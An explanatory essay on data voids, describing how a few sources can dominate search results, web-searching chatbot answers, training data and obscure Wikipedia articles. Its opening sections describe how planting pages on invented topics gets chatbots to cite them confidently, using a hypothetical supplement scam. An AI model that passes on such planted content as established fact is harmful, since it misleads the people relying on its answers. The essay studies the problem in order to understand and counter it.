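# Data voids and the control of language models by a few sources on rarely discussed topics

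## What is a data void, and why might it matter for language models?

A data void is a search query or subject with little or no reliable material, so that a few pages can fill the results. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented supplement called "Ulvexa". A seller chooses a name that appears nowhere on the web and publishes a few pages about the product. The seller then joins a forum for parents, writes that only Ulvexa helped their child, and urges the others to look it up. A parent on the forum asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe for children. The chatbot searches the web, finds the seller's pages because there are no others, and gives a confident answer with a handful of citations, all of which lead back to the seller.

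Ulvexa is hypothetical, but Guerra and colleagues also tested real chatbots on 56 made-up topics. They planted one page about each topic, and that page turned up in 31% of the responses. Chatbots are also becoming a common way to look things up. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from 48 countries showing that 10% of people use chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

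### Origin and definition of the term

The term "data void" comes from work on search engines. In 2016 Michael Golebiewski, a project manager at Microsoft's Bing, and the researcher danah boyd noticed people trying to dominate the results for search terms that hardly anyone used. New brands had long done this by choosing unique names. The newcomers, boyd recalls in *Making Sense of Data Voids* (Data & Society, August 2024), were conspiracy theorists, supplement salesmen and hate groups, who built whole networks of pages around a term so that curious searchers would keep finding more. Golebiewski called the gap they exploited a data void. By boyd's account, Google called it an "information gap" instead because a Microsoft employee had coined the original name.

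*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, May 2018) gave the first published definition of data voids as search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A term can therefore be a data void even if it returns plenty of results. Their example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page held mostly entries that services such as AccuWeather and Yellowpages generate for every town in the country. Bing received so few searches for the name in February 2018 that the two researchers suspected they had made them all themselves. Almost anyone could have put a new website on that first page with a little search engine optimization (SEO), which means writing and linking pages so that they rank higher.

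A fuller report under the same title followed in October 2019. Golebiewski and boyd (2019) sorted voids into five types, including breaking news and outdated terms, and observed that most voids do no harm until an event leads many people to search for the same term.

### How search engines and language models produce answers

A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a query. Google's guide for website owners describes three stages. First, programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and download what they find. Google then analyses each page and may store it in an index, a very large database. When someone enters a query, the engine finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by quality and relevance, using hundreds of factors. Golebiewski and boyd list some of the signals that engines use, including a page's text and title, the searcher's location, and what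 earlier searchers did. For an obscure query, the engine has few pages and few earlier searches to draw on, and it ranks whatever it has. In her essay for Data & Society, boyd recalls that search engines at that time never displayed a message saying there was not enough information, because their designers had built them to return something. Users also rarely looked past the first page of results; on Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led anyone to the second.

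A language model can answer without looking anything up. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its development, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in text from a huge collection of documents, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which a model completes almost at random early in training and later completes with "right", "around" or "back". The collection includes public web pages, forums and blogs, but OpenAI filters out some material, such as spam. OpenAI says the finished model holds no copies of these documents. Each document has a small effect on the weights, mixed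 with the effects of all the others.

Post-training then uses example answers and ratings to turn the pretrained model into an assistant, so the people who supply them also shape its replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, states that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used, rather than from larger models alone.

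A web-searching model also runs queries while answering and writes its answer from the pages it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a molecule called CCR8. ChatGPT turns the question into the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", reviews the results, and may then send narrower queries. Google describes a similar procedure for the AI answers in its own search engine, where a question about a weedy lawn also triggers searches for herbicides and ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Many web-searching models have no index of their own. Kerche and colleagues point out that they often get their results from conventional search engines, so content that fills a data void there can end up in the model's answer.

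A search engine shows a ranked list, while a language model condenses what it finds into one text. Kerche and colleagues argue that this makes people less likely to click on a link or notice which sources the reply is based on. Guerra and colleagues add that readers can see an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums on a results page but not in a fluent answer. OpenAI warns users that results and citations can be wrong, and advises them to open the cited page and check that it supports the answer. This check helps less in a data void, because the parent who opens the seller's page will find that it supports the answer.

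### The retrieval route and the training route

Here, a contributor is any person or coordinated group that supplies text, edits or feedback that a search engine, encyclopedia or model uses. Contributors can influence a model's answer in two ways. On the retrieval route, the model retrieves their pages when it answers. On the training route, their documents or feedback helped set the model's weights, perhaps long before anyone asked the question.

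A new page can influence answers through retrieval as soon as a search returns it, and it stops doing so when it disappears or better pages outrank it. The answer may also link to the page, which lets readers check the source. To influence answers through training, the page has to exist when the developer collects the data. Any effect then lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model, and an answer from memory normally doesn't show where a claim came from.

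OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to gather pages that may go into training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search. According to Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024), the company does not use OAI-SearchBot to train its models. A site owner can therefore allow one crawler and block the other. Google separates the two uses less clearly, telling site owners that the models in its search engine use crawlable pages both to learn patterns and to ground their answers.

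Evidence about one route may not apply to the other. Guerra and colleagues left training out of their experiment, so their 31% applies only to retrieval. According to them, models tend to search the web when a subject is missing from their training data, so questions about voids will probably often involve retrieval. A model without a search tool can rely only on what it learned in training.

### Corpus share and topic share

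A contributor's corpus share is the fraction of all documents in a collection that they wrote, and their topic share is the fraction of the documents on one subject that they wrote. If the contributor writes *k* documents, all on one subject, while everyone else writes *m* documents on it and the whole collection holds *N*, then the corpus share is *k*/*N* and the topic share is *k*/(*k* + *m*).

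In a hypothetical corpus of 10 billion documents, one contributor writes 30, either on a widely discussed subject or a rarely discussed one.

| Subject | Contributor's documents | Other documents on the subject | Corpus share | Topic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely discussed | 30 | 2,000,000 | 3 in a billion | about 0.0015% |
| Rarely discussed | 30 | 40 | 3 in a billion | about 43% |

Both rows have the same amount of writing and the same corpus share, but their topic shares differ by a factor of more than 28,000.

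The size of training sets can make this easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the company's datasets at trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and very few contributors could supply a noticeable share of that. But limiting a contributor's share of the corpus does not limit their share of the documents on a particular topic. Suppose a developer allowed no contributor more than one millionth of the corpus, which is 10,000 documents in the example. A contributor who used the whole allowance on the rarely discussed subject would supply 99.6% of the documents about it. To keep everyone below 10% of that subject, the developer would have to limit each contributor to 4 documents. On the widely discussed subject, the same 10% ceiling would allow each contributor more than 220,000. The limit therefore has to vary by subject,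 depending on how much other people have written about it.

A topic share of 43% does not mean that a model will repeat the contributor's claims 43% of the time. How the model responds has to be tested. Seventy documents among ten billion might have almost no effect on the weights, whoever wrote them. Copies may add little to the contributor's share, because OpenAI takes steps to remove duplicates from its training data. If the contributor's 30 documents were copies of one page and only one survived, the topic share would fall from 43% to about 2%.

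When a model uses retrieval, it reads only the pages that a search returns, and a source can rank highly even if it produced few of the pages on the topic. Joshua Benton described an example in Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019). In 2004 the organisers of a contest announced a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web, "nigritude ultramarine", and offered an iPod mini to whoever could get a page to the top of Google's results for it. SEO consultants flooded the web with the phrase, but the blogger Anil Dash won by writing a single post and asking his readers to link to it. His share of the pages on the topic must have been tiny, yet his post was still the first result fifteen years later.

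### Expert, advocate and deceiver

Dash did no harm by winning, and a source's share of a topic doesn't reveal its motive. Suppose the rarely discussed subject in the example is a medicinal plant. The author of the 30 documents would hold 43% of the topic whatever their motive. They might be an honest botanist who has studied the plant for decades and happens to be the only one who does, a grower who believes in the plant and writes nothing false but leaves out the trials that went badly, or someone like the seller of Ulvexa, who knows that the claims are untrue.

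An answer that draws on the botanist is probably right, although nobody else is there to catch her occasional mistakes. The grower's pages could leave a false impression even if every sentence is accurate. The seller's pages are wrong. On a well-covered subject, other writers would contradict the seller and supply what the grower omits, but a void has few or no other writers. Google tells site owners that a unique, first-hand point of view can help a page stand out to its AI systems. The only person writing about a subject can offer one almost by default, whatever their motive.

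A source may also dominate a topic without trying to promote a message. Golebiewski and boyd found that image searches for "CEO" tended to return dozens of pictures of white men. They attributed this partly to who actually holds the job and partly to stock-photo companies, which mostly depicted CEOs as white men and labelled their pictures accordingly. Searchers who clicked on those pictures probably reinforced the pattern.

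Guerra and colleagues concede that people may ultimately have to judge whether a text is crafted disinformation or a niche, minority or emerging view. An automatic rule against subjects with one dominant author would exclude the botanist's writing as well as the seller's.

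## How do small groups take over search results for obscure queries?

To take over a search term, a group must get its pages onto the first page of results and keep other pages off it. Search engines rank pages against one another, so how hard this is depends on who else has written about the subject. A new page about basketball competes with leagues, newspapers and encyclopedias that thousands of other sites link to, while one about tiny Harrold-Oklaunion competes mostly with automatically generated listings.

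### Why obscure queries are cheap to win

Few pages contain an unusual phrase, so somebody who puts it in a title and repeats it in the text can outrank a far better-known publisher that never uses it. A handful of links can also put a page ahead on a subject that hardly anyone links to. PageRank, the ranking method that Google's founders published in 1998, gives a page a higher score if many pages link to it, and links from high-scoring pages count for more. Search engines also favour recent pages for some queries, which helps anyone still writing about a subject after others have stopped.

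A few dozen people could supply most of the past searches and clicks that an engine has for a rare query, so early success makes later success easier. The suggestions that appear while someone types also come from past queries. When Golebiewski and boyd typed "black on white" in 2018, the suggestions included "crime statistics" and "homicides" as well as "pottery" and "fabric".

Businesses used these methods first, and most SEO is harmless, such as a plumber putting the town's name in a page title. The 2004 contest over "nigritude ultramarine" was a playful version. According to Nieman Lab, consultants bought hyphenated domain names and adjusted their text as soon as they learned the phrase, and many later called Anil Dash's victory unfair because he relied on the reputation of an established blog.

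Bloggers created "Google bombs" by agreeing on an odd phrase and using it as the clickable text of links to one page. In 2003 they linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography, which rose to the top of Google's results for the phrase even though the page did not contain it. Hardly anyone else was using those words as link text, so a few bloggers were enough. A group with no popular blogs of its own can post on Reddit, Twitter or Wikipedia instead, because search engines already rank those sites well.

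### Five kinds of data void

Golebiewski and boyd's 2019 report divides data voids into breaking news, strategic new terms, outdated terms, fragmented concepts and problematic queries.

The standard example of a breaking-news void is Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town where a gunman attacked a Baptist church on 5 November 2017. According to *The Fragmentation of Truth* (boyd, 2019), apparently nobody had searched for the town in the previous two years, so the first people to look it up found property listings and census data. When searches for a subject with little coverage suddenly increase, Google draws on Twitter and Reddit for newer material. Far-right groups posted there that the gunman belonged to Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, and used fake accounts to suggest the same to journalists. Within hours they had influenced the first page of results and got "Antifa" into the search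 suggestions.

A Newsweek journalist noticed the campaign and wrote about it under the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Google cut long headlines to fit its layout, so searchers saw the accusation without the words that attributed it. In her 2019 talk boyd said this lasted 72 hours, and in a later one she said 24. The void eventually closed, but many people had already searched by then. *Filling the Data Void* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) compared the timing of searches with the timing of news coverage and found that the Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa story hours or even days after searches had died down, although the San Antonio Express and a few blogs were quicker.

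"Crisis actor" is the best-known strategic term. It originally meant someone who plays a victim in an emergency drill. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, conspiracy theorists applied it to people who spoke about the massacre on television, claiming the government had hired them. They spent years producing videos and pages around the phrase while few others used it. In February 2018, after a shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, they accused a surviving student, David Hogg, of being a crisis actor, and Anderson Cooper interviewed him about the accusation on CNN. Searches for the phrase peaked the next morning.

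By then Vox and USA Today were publishing rebuttals, and EC and colleagues think anyone searching would almost certainly have found accurate material. Nieman Lab quotes a less hopeful account from the 2019 report, in which conspiratorial pages came first in nearly every search until debunking videos began to outrank them. Those older pages had an advantage because their makers had spent years linking them together. In August 2019 the top YouTube result for Robbie Parker, the father of a child murdered at Sandy Hook, was still a video calling him a crisis actor.

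Political consultants had long promoted their own phrases. In the 1990s, Frank Luntz gave Republicans in Congress terms such as "death tax", which they repeated until journalists adopted them. The people behind "crisis actor" filled the search results for the phrase with their own material before journalists picked it up, so that audiences who looked it up would find that material.

*Agnotology and Epistemological Fragmentation* (boyd, 2019) gives "social justice" as an example of an outdated term. A student who hears the phrase in class and looks it up on YouTube first finds a polished video from PragerU, a conservative media organisation, suggesting that social justice is a manufactured idea meant to suppress the viewer. "Outdated" seems the wrong word, since lecturers were still using the phrase. YouTube lacked explanatory videos because libraries and archives preferred to publish on their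 own sites. "Negro" fits the category better. Few people make new material with the word, and boyd found that YouTube returned mostly archive footage, including a clip of Ronald Reagan making a racist remark, with racist comments below it and no explanation of the context.

A fragmented concept is one subject that people describe with two vocabularies. In a 2020 talk, published as *danah boyd Closing Keynote NISO Plus 2020* (2023), boyd pointed out that "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" brought up entirely different videos on YouTube. The subject has plenty of coverage across the two sets of results, but a searcher sees only one set. A group that persuades people to search with the less common wording has fewer competitors in the results.

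With problematic queries, the question itself tends to attract bad answers. Historians had little reason to make videos titled "Did the Holocaust happen?", and in 2019 the first YouTube result for that question came from a Holocaust denier. YouTube added a link to Wikipedia's article on Holocaust denial, but commenters under the video directed viewers to a longer film that deniers considered more persuasive. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, later produced material to fill the gap.

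These categories overlap. EC and colleagues list "black on white crime" as a strategic term, while Golebiewski and boyd's 2018 paper puts it under problematic search terms. The distinctions still help in deciding how to respond to a void. The 2019 report judges that search engines can handle problematic queries and outdated terms much more easily than new terms or breaking news. People repeat the same problematic query for years, which leaves time to publish better pages, but nobody could have prepared pages about the Sutherland Springs shooting before it happened.

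### How people come to search for the phrase

Filling a void achieves little unless people search for the phrase, and usually someone has to introduce them to it first. Francesca Tripodi, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, has studied how American conservatives do this. In a talk written up as Tripodi and Moeller (2025), *Data Voids and Echo Chambers*, she argues that besides posting a lot of material online, groups need podcasts, radio and television personalities to make an otherwise meaningless phrase interesting.

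Her main example is "stop the steal", the slogan of people who falsely claimed that Donald Trump lost the 2020 presidential election because of fraud. Google's data on search volume shows small rises in 2016 and 2018, a peak before the 2020 election and another spike just before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. So the slogan was in use four years before most people heard it. In the days before the attack, Google completed "stop the" with "steal rally", and the results directed people to the nearest rally.

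Public figures can also encourage people to search by telling them to trust nobody and find out for themselves. People may trust a claim more if they find it through their own search than if a politician tells them, even if the politician chose the search terms. Tripodi compares this effect to flat-pack furniture, which people value more because they assembled it.

The wording of a query also affects what people find. Tripodi compared two searches about voting in Washington State. "Noncitizen voting rights Washington State" led to official pages, whereas "illegal alien voter fraud Spokane WA" led mainly to a newspaper article almost two decades old. She presents this as an illustration, not a controlled test. People who share a concern but start from different assumptions get different results without anyone directing them, and a group can exploit this by promoting the second wording.

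The most serious documented case is Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. In his manifesto, he wrote that he read Wikipedia's article about Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager killed by a neighbourhood-watch volunteer, and then searched Google for "black on white crime". The first website he found belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. According to boyd, somebody had deliberately put the phrase in the Wikipedia article so that readers would search for it. Roof's account doesn't prove that he would have been harmless without that search. After the murders, journalists wrote about the phrase and its search results became more varied, but white nationalists switched to promoting the phrase "white victims of crimes by blacks".

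Some promoters share links that run a search limited to a single website, so anyone who clicks sees the results without typing anything. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media as links to search results. Some of the queries used the "site:" operator to set this limit, such as "covid vaccine detox site:naturalnews.com". This works even on a subject with millions of good pages, because the search engine leaves out every page from other sites.

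### Does searching make people believe false news?

Schools and fact-checking groups often advise people to look up a doubtful story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments in the United States, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They chose popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, had professional fact-checkers rate them, and asked members of the public whether the articles were true, encouraging some to search online first. The table shows how much searching increased the proportion of ratings in which people judged a false or misleading article to be true in the first four experiments.

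| Experiment | Comparison | Time since publication | Ratings | Increase in "true" ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, with and without encouragement | Up to 48 hours | 2,275 | 5.7 percentage points |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | Up to 48 hours | 2,020 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | Same people before and after searching | 3 to 6 months | 1,964 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | Same people before and after searching, COVID-19 articles | Up to 72 hours | 772 | 6.7 points |

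These are relative increases of about a fifth. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false". The first experiment gives weaker support, because the difference was not statistically significant when people used a seven-point scale. The third experiment's result is perhaps the most surprising, since fact-checkers had had months to respond, but Aslett and colleagues point out that fact-checkers never check most false stories.

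In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results that participants saw. The increase in belief was concentrated among people whose results were of lower quality. This fits a data void, but the experiment did not assign results at random. People who already believed an article may have got worse results because they copied its distinctive wording into Google. Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sites, which suggests that they were responding to apparent confirmation whether or not a story was true.

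*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite effect. After searching, its 104 participants rated misleading videos as less credible, and the average score for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Their ratings were already low before they searched, so fewer of them may have been looking for confirmation. The topic alone can't explain the difference, because Aslett and colleagues' fourth experiment was also about COVID-19.

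None of these experiments identifies who wrote the pages that people found. Aslett and colleagues suggest that low-quality sites often reuse one another's stories, which makes a single claim seem to have several independent sources. A small group could create the same impression by publishing one story on several sites.

### What search companies have done

Between 2020 and 2022 Google introduced three banners to warn users when results don't match the query well, are changing quickly or may be unreliable. Robertson and colleagues ran their 1.4 million queries in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024 to see how often the banners appeared. About 1% of the queries produced a banner, nearly always the one for poor matches. The banner for unreliable results appeared for 301 queries (0.021%) in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third.

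Google's warning was also inconsistent. In June 2024 the researchers searched for the same 301 queries 73 times over about two weeks. The warning appeared every time for 40 queries, never for 166, and only some of the time for 90. For 25 of those 90, it appeared whenever one particular page was in the results and at no other time, but most of the 90 had no such simple explanation. Queries that restricted the results to named websites never produced the warning. Google's announcement had presented it as a judgment on the results as a whole, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that the company may not have wanted to single out a site.

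The researchers also estimated how many warnings were missing, using existing quality scores for websites that run from 0 to 1. In October 2023, 0.83% of results pages had an average score of 0.5 or less, about 40 times as many as had a warning. Using a model trained on Google's warnings, the researchers estimated 1.16%. These estimates depend heavily on which pages are counted as needing a warning. Only 17.9% of the pages Google labeled fell below the 0.5 threshold, so Google and the researchers were mostly flagging different pages.

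The warning seems to have disappeared in August 2024, around the time of one of Google's major ranking updates. Many of the queries that used to trigger it still returned poor sites, which suggests that better results had not made it unnecessary. Among queries with a warning in both of the first two rounds, average quality barely changed, from 0.627 in March to 0.619 in September. Across all queries, average quality rose from 0.782 to 0.792 over the whole study, during which Google completed three general updates and two aimed at spam. These averages could hide larger improvements for particular subjects.

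It isn't clear that more warnings would have helped. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, ran three experiments in which 3,196 people saw mock results pages about COVID-19. The last experiment tested warning banners. One banner about unreliable sources made people trust accurate results less, and the researchers couldn't establish whether it also made them trust false ones less. But at least nine out of ten results on each page were accurate. In a data void there may be no accurate result for a warning to discredit, so this side effect would matter less.

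Search companies also try to rank established sources higher. Google employs people to judge whether pages are trustworthy, and EC and colleagues report that pages judged likely to mislead or cause harm rank lower. Engines can differ greatly in this respect. *Online Information of Vaccines* counted pages opposed to vaccination among the top 30 results for English searches and found none on the American version of Google, two on the British version, seven on Bing and 16 on the smaller engine Mojeek. But hospitals, universities and health agencies have written thousands of pages about vaccines, and favouring established sources can't help much on a subject that none of them has covered.

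Golebiewski and boyd argue that if malicious pages are removed, new ones will soon replace them unless somebody supplies something better. Bing restricted the suggestions that appear after "Jews are", which keeps the engine from suggesting hateful searches but doesn't change the results for anyone who types one in full.

### Filling the void with better pages

In *Data Void Exploits*, Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2025) studied how best to supply the missing pages. To measure which side was ahead, they scored each page in the top 50 results as 1 divided by its rank, then added up the scores for each side. A side with only the first result scores 1, while a side with the second, third and fourth results scores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 1.08, and is slightly ahead.

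Researchers studied how search results changed for Nellie Ohr, whose name appeared in 2017 in a conspiracy theory about the investigation into Donald Trump's links with Russia. QAnon followers spread unverified claims about her on Reddit and Twitter before authoritative sources had written anything, and large conservative outlets repeated her name in 2018. Pages supporting the theory filled the results first. Pages disputing it then rose too, doing best when the mainstream press took up the story, and the rankings settled after about two years. The researchers reconstructed the old rankings by limiting Google searches to particular dates, which only approximates what people saw at the time.

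They then simulated the contest as a game, with a search engine over Wikipedia pages standing in for the web. On each turn, a disinformer and a mitigator each add one page from a fixed supply. The mitigator can choose pages at random, start with the most relevant and best-connected, or balance those qualities against cost. Starting with the strongest pages beat random choice 95% of the time, though a mitigator could do better than random and still be behind the disinformer. Strategy mattered most early on. Mannino and colleagues recommend the cheaper, balanced strategy for anyone with a limited budget.

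This advice assumes that the mitigator already knows which phrase to watch and has well-connected pages available. A newspaper might meet both conditions, but a family that is the subject of a conspiracy theory probably wouldn't. Groups with an agenda also have more reason to write about an obscure phrase than others have to correct them.

### How much harm do data voids do?

Most data voids never matter, because hardly anyone searches for them. Robertson and colleagues studied queries that people had been encouraged to search for, and even these seldom led to poor results. Only 0.1% of the queries contained a word from the researchers' list of conspiracy terms. They calculate that Google users might still run into 38.5 million data voids a day, assuming a rate of 0.77% and 5 billion daily searches. This is at best a rough guess because, as they acknowledge, their queries don't represent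 what people normally search for.

Golebiewski and boyd therefore see the main danger in sudden surges in searches. EC and colleagues doubt this, because surges also attract journalists. During the Iowa caucuses of February 2020, when a faulty app delayed the results and rumours of vote-rigging spread, outlets including MSNBC published corrections while searches were still rising, and in some cases slightly before. EC and colleagues think the years when few people search for a term may do more damage. Between 2012 and 2018 few people searched for "crisis actor", but those who did found almost nothing to contradict the conspiracy theory, and some of them joined the community that was ready to promote it after Parkland.

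## How do a few editors come to control obscure encyclopedia articles?

Volunteers write Wikipedia and check one another's work. Anyone can edit most articles or undo someone else's edit. This works well on pages that many people read, but on an obscure page, the only person who knows enough to check an edit may be the one who made it.

### How Wikipedia corrects errors

Wikipedia's volunteer editors can put a page on a personal watchlist, which shows them every later change to it. Some also patrol recent changes and new articles for vandalism or anything suspicious. Wikipedia requires that readers be able to check claims against published sources, so any editor may remove a claim that has none. Editors also elect administrators, who can delete pages, lock them and block people from editing.

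The encyclopedia's safeguards depend on somebody taking an interest in the page. A watchlist doesn't protect a page that nobody has added to one. Patrollers look at new articles briefly and can't be experts on most subjects. A citation proves little until somebody checks the source, which may be an old book in Russian. Administrators mostly respond to complaints, and when a page has only one active editor, there is nobody else to complain.

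Wikipedia also has far more articles than editors. Thompson and Hanley report in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia* that the English edition had 5.3 million articles and roughly 120,000 active editors in 2017, or about 44 articles for each editor. They also cite a 2009 estimate that the busiest 1% of editors made 55% of all edits.

Figures on watchers are harder to get. Only administrators can see the list of pages that nobody watches, and Wikipedia normally hides the exact number of watchers when there are fewer than 30, because vandals could use this information to choose targets. Readership gives a rough idea of how much attention an article gets. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, found that the median genuine article in their sample had 3.5 views a day, and 85% had fewer than ten.

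### How long do hoaxes last?

Kumar and colleagues studied 21,218 English Wikipedia articles about invented people, places and events, which editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted. Patrollers look at 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day, and they catch most hoaxes immediately.

| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
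| One month | 96% |
| One year | about 99% |

Detection slows after the first hour. A hoax that survives its first day has a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. Patrollers have moved on by then, so its removal depends on a suspicious reader. Few people read these articles, and the median hoax that lasted a week had three views a day. Hoaxes with more daily views had a slight tendency to disappear sooner, but 24 collected more than 10,000 views each before anyone flagged them.

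These figures cover only the hoaxes that somebody found, so they overstate how quickly Wikipedia catches them. They also leave out false statements in otherwise accurate articles, because Wikipedia has no tag that marks a single fact as a hoax. Anyone who wants to slant a subject would probably add false statements to an accurate article rather than invent a whole one.

Kumar and colleagues compared 301 hoaxes that had lasted at least a month and drawn five or more views a day with hoaxes caught at patrol and genuine articles from the same dates. The surviving hoaxes had a median length of 134 words, against 71 for genuine articles. They also had a median of 11 links to other Wikipedia articles, almost as many as genuine articles had, while the median hoax caught at patrol had none.

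Some hoaxers seem to have mentioned their subjects in other articles before creating the hoax. The titles of 40% of successful hoaxes appeared in other articles before the hoax was created, compared with 20% of failed ones. Some of these matches are coincidences, since the method only looked for the same words. But 24% of the first mentions were added less than an hour before the hoax, compared with under 5% for genuine articles. Anonymous users added 45% of the first mentions for hoaxes and 19% for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of those users were the hoaxers.

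Ordinary readers are bad at spotting hoax articles. The researchers showed people 320 pairs of similar-looking articles, one hoax and one genuine, and asked them to pick out the hoax without looking anything up. Participants were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that also used the author's editing history and the article's connections to other pages was right 86% of the time, but it did no better than guessing when it could use only appearance. The researchers then ran a version of the program over Wikipedia and found hoaxes including an article about an invented popcorn entrepreneur, Steve Moertel, which had lasted almost seven years.

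Some long-lived hoaxes took little work. In May 2005, somebody spent eleven minutes on Wikipedia and left an unsourced two-sentence article about an invented Aboriginal god named Jar'Edo Wens, probably the name "Jared Owens" with different spacing. Wikipedia did not yet require people to log in before creating articles, and editors did not start patrolling new pages until 2007. Nobody noticed the hoax until November 2014. By the time editors deleted it the following March, at least one nonfiction book had listed Jar'Edo Wens as a real god.

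### One writer whom nobody checks

Between 2012 and 2022, a contributor to the Chinese Wikipedia who called herself Zhemao wrote more than 200 linked articles about events in Russian history that never happened. One described a large silver mine at Kashin, including its soil, its refining methods and the people who worked there. Kashin is a real town, but it had no such mine. The longest article was nearly the length of a novel and covered three imaginary Tatar uprisings, with a map that Zhemao drew herself.

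She later said that she was a housewife who could not read Russian. She had put Russian sources through translation software and made up whatever she could not follow, then wrote further articles to fill the gaps in her earlier inventions. Other editors believed she had a doctorate from Moscow State University. She ran at least four more accounts, posing as a doctoral student at Peking University on one of them, and used them to support her own edits. Wikipedia's editors chose her work on the Soviet deportation of Chinese people as a featured article, a mark of high quality, and translators translated it for the English, Arabic and Russian editions.

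Zhemao cited sources, including a nonexistent Chinese translation of a real 29-volume history of Russia. Editors checked that her articles had references and weren't copied from elsewhere, but assumed in good faith that the obscure books supported the text.

The Chinese novelist Yifan uncovered the hoax while looking for material for a book. He liked the story of the silver mine but noticed that the Russian Wikipedia's articles on these subjects were much shorter or missing. A reference about medieval mining led to an article on modern automated mining, and Russian speakers who checked other references for him found that some of the editions or pages did not exist. He published his findings in June 2022. Zhemao apologised that month, and editors blocked her accounts and deleted most of the articles. They were still working through her changes to more than 300 pages a month later.

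The Scots Wikipedia had a similar problem with its language. Scots is spoken in Scotland and is closely related to English. Over about seven years, an American teenager who did not speak Scots created more than 20,000 articles, at least a third of the edition, and became one of its administrators. Many of the articles consisted of English sentences with some words replaced by Scots ones from an online dictionary. A Reddit user pointed this out in August 2020, which made international news. Few Scots speakers had been reading or correcting the edition, probably because they can all read the much larger English one.

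Neither writer seems to have been promoting a cause. Zhemao blamed loneliness, and the teenager apparently thought he was helping. But anyone who used the Scots edition to learn written Scots, or to train a language model, would have picked up one person's mistakes.

### Machine translation in small editions

Writing in a language one doesn't know has become much easier since then. In January 2019 Wikipedia added Google Translate to the tool that editors use to translate articles. Zhu and Walker (2026), in *The AI Democratization Paradox*, compared more than 100 language editions, some of which got Google Translate later than others or not at all. They estimate that Google Translate increased the number of translated articles by 139%, with no loss of quality or readership.

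The largest editions gained three to four times as much as middle-sized ones and over ten times as much as the smallest. The average result on quality is therefore weak evidence about the smallest editions. Zhu and Walker describe a division of labour in which someone who knows the subject makes a machine draft and a native speaker tidies it up. They warn that a community with few editors may be unable to keep up with the drafts.

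In 2025, volunteers working on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated, without a systematic count, that between 40% and 60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. That year, the volunteer who ran the Greenlandic edition asked for it to be closed because hardly any Greenlandic speakers were writing for it, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

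More fluent software can make errors harder to spot. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes translations by paid contributors in which AI tools had swapped sources, added unsourced sentences, or cited unrelated material. Editors caught these errors and restricted some of the contributors. As with Zhemao, they had to open the references to find the problem, and a small Wikipedia edition may have no one who checks them.

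### A group that runs the administration

Each language edition of Wikipedia largely governs itself. Its editors elect administrators, who can block other editors. In a small edition, a few allies can win an election and then block their critics to keep them from voting in the next one.

The best-known example is the Croatian Wikipedia. In 2014, fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month there, and about 150 made more than five. In 2013, Croatian media reported that the edition played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as an ally of Nazi Germany, and Croatia's education minister advised students not to use it. Despite this criticism, the administrators stayed in charge for another seven years.

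The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers, concluded in a 2021 assessment that a group of editors close to the radical right had effectively controlled the Croatian edition from at least 2011 to 2020. The group had deliberately distorted articles, including those on the Second World War, and had abused its powers to influence elections and get rid of opponents. Critics could move to the Serbo-Croatian or English editions, which was sensible for each of them but left the group with even less opposition.

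Local editors couldn't remove the group while it controlled blocks and votes. In late 2020, editors from across Wikipedia's language editions banned the group's most prominent administrator from every edition. Others in the group then lost their powers.

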